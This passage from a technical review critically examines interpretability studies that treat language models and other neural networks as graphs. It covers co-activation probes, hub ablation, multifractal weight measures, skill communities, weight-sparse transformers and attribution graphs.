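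The graphs also predicted facts about a text's subject better than the average activations did, but by a smaller margin. For the year of a work of art, the best R² rose from 0.34 to 0.54 in GPT-2 and from 0.46 to 0.55 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. For the coordinates of a place, it rose from 0.57 to 0.65 in GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### What the probe may be using

The graph probe receives far more information than the activation probe. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 entries, which form 294,528 different pairs. Zheng and colleagues partly control for this by using sparse graphs and by using a graph neural network as a probe, which has far fewer parameters because it shares them between edges. But even 1% of the pairs is about 2,900 correlations, almost four times the number of activations, and they don't give the activation probe an equally large input.

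The comparison is also uneven because an average activation discards variation from token to token, while correlations are computed from it. The graph's advantage could therefore come from that variation, not from anything specific to connections. Adding each entry's variance to the activation probe would be a simple first check.

The length of the text may also help the probe. Two unrelated series of independent values typically have a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.06 over 256 tokens and 0.03 over 1,024, so the graph contains information about length. Models also tend to predict later tokens better because they have more context, which lowers the perplexity of longer texts. A probe given only the number of tokens would show how much length contributes.

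Perplexity depends on the text as well as on the model. Almost any language model predicts a legal disclaimer well and a list of surnames poorly. Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the graphs carry a lot of information about the text. They trained two graph neural networks to match graphs that different models had produced from the same text. On new texts, the correct match scored higher than a wrong one about 92% of the time for GPT-2 and Pythia, and 87% for Pythia and Qwen2.5. The probe may therefore be using the graph to identify the kind of text, having learned how difficult such texts are. Predicting GPT-2's perplexity from Qwen2.5's graphs would test this.

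A probe that estimates a model's perplexity from 294,528 correlations between neurons doesn't explain how the model produces any particular word, and it wouldn't even if its estimates were perfect. The model's output probabilities already give the exact perplexity.

### Hub neurons and their removal

To find structure they could test with an intervention, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of many texts and picked the 50 neurons with the highest total connection. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of these hub neurons were also hubs in every text's own graph. They compare this stable core to the brain's default network, a pattern of connections that persists across tasks.

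They then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero at every token and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the neurons with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%, and removing the hubs lowered it the most in all five models.

The paper doesn't say whether the drops are relative or in percentage points, but its pruning results for the 1.5B model suggest that they are relative. That model still scored just over 51% after a drop of 11.73%, so it must have started at around 58% to 63%. A loss of 57.5 percentage points would leave it at about 5% or less, far below the 25% that guessing among four answers gives. A relative drop would leave it at about 25%. The last column shows where each model would have started if removing the hubs had reduced it to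 guessing:

| Model | Drop after removing hubs | Starting accuracy if the result is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% |

These scores are plausible for models of these sizes. If the interpretation is right, all the models fall to the level of guessing, and the larger ones lose more because they start with higher scores, not because they depend more on their hubs.

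The hubs are clearly necessary, since removing about nine of the 896 neurons in the smallest model has this effect. But it's hard to tell what the hubs do when the model fails on every subject, just as it was hard to tell what a transistor did when all three games failed in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor. The experiment also doesn't test the correlations that the probe uses, because the probe relies on differences between the graphs of different texts, and the hubs are common to them.

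### Whether the hubs are outliers

The hubs may be entries of the hidden state that researchers already knew take enormous values in many transformers, often only at the first token or a few others. Such values can create strong correlations on their own. If two entries vary independently over 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 1, except that both are 100 at the first token, their correlation is about 0.95. Several entries with enormous values at the same token would therefore all be strongly connected to each other, and they would be hubs in every text.

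Outliers could also explain why removing the hubs is so harmful. Qwen models divide the hidden state by its overall size before each attention and MLP step. If 895 entries are around 1 and one is 100, setting the large one to zero makes the others about 3.5 times larger after this division. The damage would then come from rescaling the whole hidden state.

The comparison with highly active neurons only partly controls for this. Removing the hubs did more damage, so the two selections differ. But if Zheng and colleagues ranked neurons by average activation, they could easily have missed one whose activation is 100 at one token and near zero elsewhere, since its average over 500 tokens is only about 0.2. They don't report whether the hubs are known outliers. Computing the correlations without the first few tokens would show whether the same hubs remain. The ablation could also replace the hubs'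 activations with their averages at each token position instead of zeros.

Calling these units neurons is also misleading. In GPT-2, the graph has 768 nodes per layer, the width of the residual stream, while each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Each entry of the residual stream is a coordinate, and the choice of coordinates is partly arbitrary. In a model like Qwen2.5, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the function the model computes.

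Such a rotation changes the correlations. For example, if two uncorrelated entries a and b have variances 4 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which have a correlation of 0.6. Rotation can therefore change a co-activation graph of the residual stream, although rescaling single entries does not. In practice, training does favour some coordinates, as the outliers show, but repeating the perplexity test after a random rotation would show whether the result depends on these particular nodes. The communities and central neurons of Horta and colleagues don't have this problem, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so fixes the coordinates.

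### Pruning, false statements and subjects

If hubs matter most, weakly connected neurons should be safe to remove. Zheng and colleagues set such neurons to zero in one middle layer of the 1.5B model. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.86% with 10% of the neurons removed and by 11.73% with 25% removed. At 25%, the model scored over 51%, compared with 30% for WANDA, an established pruning method. But WANDA was designed to remove individual weights, not whole neurons, so it is a weak baseline here. The test also covered only one layer and didn't include a comparison with removing random neurons. If the hubs are outliers, any method that spares those few neurons might do nearly as well.

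To test for hallucination, a language model's tendency to state falsehoods, Zheng and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They combined the questions with true and false answers to produce 5,918 texts and trained a graph probe to tell the texts with true answers from those with false ones. In three small models, this probe was up to 9.73% more accurate than probes based on activations. For over 80% of the questions, graphs of answers that were both true or both false were more alike than graphs of a true and a false answer. If truth made no difference, this would be expected for about half of the questions.

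However, the model read these answers rather than writing them, so the probe detects false statements in a text, which may differ from detecting that a model is making something up. True and false answers can also differ in length and wording. For example, correct answers to questions about misconceptions often contain a denial. A fair test needs false answers that match the true ones in style, and all answers to the same question must be in either the training data or the test data, not split between them.

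Zheng and colleagues also looked for specialisation by subject. The average graphs of ten subjects all had correlations above 0.9 with each other. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated with one another at over 0.98, but with law at below 0.95. The researchers also fixed single neurons of Qwen2.5-0.5B at values from −2 to 2. Fixing neuron 894 in layer 12 changed the answers to science and technology questions 3.57 times as often as those to social science questions. They picked this neuron from a sweep over many, and the most extreme result in such a sweep will look specialised partly by chance. Repeating the test on new questions would show how much of the ratio remains.

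Zheng and colleagues describe the pruning and hallucination tests as proofs of concept. They also say they haven't identified motifs, small-world structure (tight local groups with short paths between them) or modularity in these graphs. So far, the work uses little network science beyond counting connections, and most of its evidence comes from probes that treat the graph as a long list of numbers.

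### Multifractal analysis

The title of Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, suggests another graph of activity, but its edges are weights. The "dynamics" are changes in the weights during training. The method gives each edge a length of 1/|w|, so strong weights make short edges, and adds a penalty that grows steeply with the number of edges on a path. It then counts how many neurons lie within a distance r of a given neuron. If this number N grows as a power of r, the exponent D is the neuron's fractal dimension:

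N(r) ∝ r^D

Points spread evenly along a line have D = 1, because doubling the radius doubles their number. For points spread over a plane, doubling the radius quadruples the number, so D = 2.

A multifractal has different exponents in different places. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues take pᵢ(r), the share of neuron i's neighbours that lie within r, and compute

Z_q(r) = Σᵢ pᵢ(r)^q

for many values of q. High values of q emphasise neurons with many close neighbours. If d is the largest distance, the exponent τ(q) describes how Z_q grows with r/d, and its slope α(q) = dτ/dq gives the range of fractal dimensions. If every neuron had the same D, τ(q) would be qD and α would equal D for every q. The width w of the range of α would then be zero. A second number, α₀, is the most typical value of α, and under these definitions it is roughly the average of the neurons' individual exponents.

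Xiao and colleagues interpret a larger w as more varied structure and a smaller α₀ as more regular structure. They combine the two into a "degree of emergence" at training step t:

E = (w(t) / w(0)) × log( α₀(0) / α₀(t) )

If w doubles and α₀ falls from 1.2 to 1.0, E is 2 × log 1.2, or about 0.36. E is always zero at the start of training.

They applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using ten random samples of 64 neurons per layer. In models with over 100 million parameters, α₀ fell until about step 35,000 and then levelled off. E rose together with accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long context, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. E was also higher in larger models late in training.

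These correlations have the same weakness as the early studies of node strength, because training time affects both accuracy and the structural measure. On two other benchmarks, accuracy fluctuated and didn't follow E, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign that those benchmarks are of limited use. They also left the two smallest models out of the comparison because these didn't show the expected fall in α₀. In the 14-million-parameter model, α₀ rose, which would make E negative. In a better test, they trained BERT, an older language model, on data that was 80% random noise, and E fell as the model's performance declined. This shows that E doesn't just grow with training time, but it could still be following the size distribution of the weights.

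The calculation gives a strong reason to doubt such a measure. According to the paper's appendix, a neuron's neighbours are the sampled neurons in the next layer. Its nearest neighbour is the one it connects to with the largest absolute weight, and N(r) counts how many of its weights exceed a threshold, regardless of which neurons they lead to. Shuffling each neuron's outgoing weights would therefore leave w, α₀ and E the same, apart from sampling noise, although Jankowski and colleagues found that this shuffle reduced small image classifiers to guessing. Comparing the measure with the variance of the weights, as Girrbach and colleagues did for neural persistence, would show whether the multifractal calculation adds anything. The study reports no ablation and doesn't connect any part of the spectrum to a particular ability.

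### Communities of weight matrices and cognitive skills

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tried to link parts of a model to named skills. The nodes of their graph are whole weight matrices, which they call modules. Each layer has seven modules, four in the attention part and three in the MLP. They studied Llama 2 and two related chat models, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters.

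The graph doesn't record co-activation directly, but data determines its edges. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. The researchers then pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights whose loss would least affect its predictions there. A matrix that kept most of its weights counted as important for the dataset. The link between a skill and a matrix is:

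link = Σ over datasets of (questions needing the skill) × (1 − change in accuracy) × (share of weights kept)

Suppose 60 questions in one dataset and 10 in another need planning. If pruning leaves a matrix with 80% of its weights for the first dataset and 50% for the second, and changes the model's accuracy by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, the link between planning and the matrix is 60 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 + 10 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 47.2. Two skills are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same matrices, and two matrices are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same skills.

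Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills into communities with the Louvain algorithm and compared these with categories from cognitive science, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand score, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match, was between about −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models, however much the researchers pruned. A second measure, based on information theory, stayed between about −0.05 and 0.10. The communities therefore matched the cognitive categories no better than random groups would.

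The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, with all p-values below 0.05. But this result is partly circular, because the algorithm had grouped the matrices by their skills. The differences would count as evidence only if they appeared in datasets that weren't used to build the graph.

Bhandari and colleagues ran a more independent test using fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data. They trained only the matrices in the community linked to a set of skills, and compared this with training an equal number of random matrices, all matrices, or none. Training the linked community changed the weights most, but was not clearly more accurate than training random matrices. Training all matrices gave the highest accuracy. The researchers conclude that skills in these models are spread over many interacting parts, and compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals.

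The negative result may depend on the size of the nodes. A single attention matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model has almost 17 million weights, and it's unlikely that all of them serve memory and none serve language. Han and colleagues, who selected only 0.1% of the neurons for each task, found clear differences between language and several kinds of reasoning. Fine-tuning is also an indirect test of what a matrix already does, because a model can learn a task using parts that it didn't previously use for that task. Disabling each community and checking which skills get worse would be a more direct test.

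## Networks built so that their connections can be read

A weight matrix is probably too large to have only one job, but a single neuron can also have several. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the mention of a country or an open bracket. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that large language models store information about little-known people, presumably more of them than the models have neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, in which each feature is a pattern over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several patterns. Each node in a graph of neurons then combines unrelated functions, whether the edges are weights or correlations.

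### Three features in two neurons

An invented network has three inputs, each of which is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. They feed two hidden neurons without an activation function, which feed three ReLU outputs. Each output should reproduce one input. Every feature has the same weights into the hidden neurons as out of them:

| Feature | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | 1 | 0 |
| Country | −0.5 | 0.87 |
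| Bracket | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only the currency feature is present, the hidden activations are 1 and 0, and the outputs have pre-activations of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so only the currency output is active. The other two features work the same way. But if two features occur together, their outputs reach only 0.5 each, and if all three do, every output is 0. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the same tendency in trained toy networks, which can represent more features in superposition when each feature is present less often.

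Both hidden neurons have a signed strength of zero. Their absolute strengths are 4 and about 3.5, and neither number corresponds to a single feature. Ablating h₁ reduces the currency output to zero and the other two outputs to 0.75. Ablating h₂ leaves currency intact, but the network can no longer distinguish countries from brackets. Community detection can't separate the three features either, because two neurons form at most two groups. A larger network may not solve the problem, because according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, even arbitrarily large models can keep a large share of their features in superposition.

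### Forcing most weights to zero

One answer is to train networks in a way that makes them less likely to mix features. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with very few connections to write Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, compared with 1 in 10 in the pruned networks of Filan and colleagues. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough to be kept.

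A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual entries of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading a concept across many channels. Gao and colleagues also set roughly three quarters of the activations to zero. They kept one table dense, which scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the model didn't have to use its few weights for common token pairs.

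The nodes of their graph are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each non-zero weight is an edge. To find the circuit for a task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it. Each node has an adjustable number that determines whether it stays, and a training procedure changes these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

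where c sets the price of a node. Nodes outside the circuit stay fixed at their average activation over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They did this for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations.

### How the model closes a string

In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

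1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Each neuron writes its result to its own residual channel.
3. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key, which determines where the head looks, and the second as its value, which is what it copies.
4. At the end of the text, the head looks back at the opening mark and copies the positive or negative value. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

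The circuit's two neurons, key channel and value channel have 41 edges in total, of which it uses 9. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights without task data. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, whose six main channels have 283 edges.

The list circuit provides the best evidence that Gao and colleagues read the wiring correctly. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all preceding tokens, so the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even with all its other nodes in place. Dense models of similar ability made the same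 mistake. None of the node strengths, spectra or persistence values in earlier studies led to such a specific prediction about a network's errors.

### Circuit sizes and the cost of sparsity

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Rescaling a neuron cannot change this count, because non-zero weights stay non-zero. However, the comparison favours sparse models, because the pruning removes nodes rather than individual edges, and every non-zero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. Ten channels and ten neurons in a dense model have 100 edges between them, even if few of those edges matter, while most of them don't exist in a sparse model. Counting nodes, or pruning edges directly in both models, would show how much simpler the computation itself is in the sparse model.

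Gao and colleagues use ablation to support the circuits. The model can do a task with only the circuit's nodes active, and it does badly when just those nodes are disabled. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from random other inputs instead of its average, but in early attempts, this test was much harder to pass. Gao and colleagues also worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

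The method makes models much less capable. With the total number of parameters fixed, fewer non-zero weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. This is partly because hardware is faster on dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on them and only about 60 trillion otherwise. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

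They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

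*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single edges instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually. The models tested include one from Gao and colleagues and, as a dense control, Pythia-70m.

### The Dragon Hatchling

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, changed the architecture in a different way. Their language model, developed at the company Pathway, has one large population of neurons, and every layer uses the same weights. To pass signals between neurons, a matrix E compresses their activations z into a short list of numbers, and a matrix D expands the list again:

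z → ReLU(DEz)

The product G = DE contains a weight from every neuron to every other, so it defines a graph. The model that Kosowski and colleagues analysed had 32,768 neurons, and its short list had 256 entries. G therefore has over a billion entries, but they can't all be set independently because D and E have only about 17 million between them. The researchers expect most of G's entries to be noise and argue that the largest positive ones contain the signal.

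Kosowski and colleagues trained five models and examined one representative block of G in detail, covering 8,192 neurons. Keeping only entries of at least 1.2 left 46,820 edges, or 0.07% of all possible ones. The number of edges per neuron had a heavy tail, with a few hubs and many neurons that had hardly any connections. The graph also had positive modularity. A drawing of it suggests a core-periphery structure, with a densely connected centre surrounded by loosely attached nodes, but they give no score for this.

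Random graphs can also have positive modularity. But when Kosowski and colleagues lowered the threshold until the trained graph had over a million edges, its modularity barely changed, while the modularity of random graphs and of random products of two matrices fell quickly towards zero. These baselines don't necessarily have the trained graph's uneven degrees.

The heavy tail may partly reflect scale. A neuron's incoming weights in G are proportional to the size of its row in D. If these weights followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold of 1.2 would be four standard deviations above the mean, and a neuron would have an average of 0.3 incoming edges from 8,192 neurons. Doubling the size of its row would raise that average to about 186. Dividing each weight by the sizes of the row and column that produce it, as Wang did for GPT-2, would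 show which hubs remain.

Kosowski and colleagues offer only a theoretical argument linking the modularity to function. Compressing signals into a short list of numbers adds noise, and a neuron can overcome that noise if many of its incoming connections are active at once, as happens when a message comes from its own community. This explains why communities could be useful, but not what any of them does.

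Kosowski and colleagues' evidence about meaning comes from a different graph, which changes while the model reads. An edge in this graph strengthens when activity in one neuron leads another in the next layer to fire. In a model trained on translations of European Parliament debates, they searched for edges that distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences. One edge strengthened after currency names, including both "British Pound" and "livre sterling". They then compared 50 generated sentences about currencies with 50 about other European politics. The edge was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95% of the possible pairs.

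This shows that the edge tracks a concept, but not that the model relies on it. One could test this by setting the edge to zero and checking whether the model translates currency names worse than other words. The result also doesn't explain the hubs or communities in G, because it concerns the model's running state and not its trained weights.

Unlike weight sparsity, this design did not seem to make networks less capable. In Kosowski and colleagues' own tests, it rivalled GPT-2-style transformers with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is a modest standard.

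### Graphs whose nodes are features

The other approach keeps the network but changes the nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers of a language model. The second network has many more units than the original, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only a few are active at a time. Many of these units respond to one recognisable concept, so they can represent features.

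For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the imitation misses. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two. Girrbach and colleagues also multiplied weights by activations, but their nodes were neurons. In an attribution graph, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, so a researcher can see how much each source contributed.

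For example, the model completed an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" as DAG. In the graph, a path starts from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG".

An attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning ranks nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output, much as a centrality measure would. It typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain.

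The graph describes a stand-in for the model, which may work differently inside. Without the error terms, the best stand-in for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model for only half of the test prompts. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph's predictions by changing the activity of chosen features. Other features and the output mostly responded as predicted.

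Ameisen and colleagues also tried reading only the weights between features, without a prompt. These weights were often harder to interpret, because superposition creates weights that serve no purpose. In the invented network with three features, following the weights from input to output gives each feature a connection of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the others. The six negative connections exist only because the three features share two neurons. Using features as nodes therefore doesn't remove the need for input data, although the weights alone helped explain how the model adds small numbers.

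Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models, so researchers outside the company can also apply network science to these graphs.

### Modularity in a graph of features

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had already computed modularity on a graph of features. They assumed that a layer has no more features than neurons, so finding the features only requires choosing new coordinates. Their method discards directions in which the activations hardly vary and directions that don't affect the next layer. It then rotates the rest so that each should interact with as few others as possible. Each edge measures how strongly one feature influences another, averaged over the data. Bushnaq and colleagues used the logarithms of these strengths and searched for communities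 with the Leiden algorithm.

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks are known to represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so each frequency should form its own community. In the simplest of the five networks, the communities mostly separated the frequencies, though the researchers had adjusted the setting that controls community size. The results for the other four were less clear, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't find such modules reliably.

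Bushnaq and colleagues got a better result by intervening on a single node. In MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, one direction in each layer distinguished animals from vehicles, and setting this feature to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This predicted improvement is good evidence for their interpretation, since a drop in accuracy could have had many other causes.

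In GPT-2, they could remove 80–95% of the interactions if they let the loss rise by 0.1, which is a fairly large increase. Yet most of the features had no clear meaning, and they found no evidence of modularity. They suspect that their assumption fails for language models because these have more features than dimensions. Attribution graphs don't need that assumption, so dividing them into communities and then suppressing one community at a time would be a fairer test of whether a language model's features form modules.
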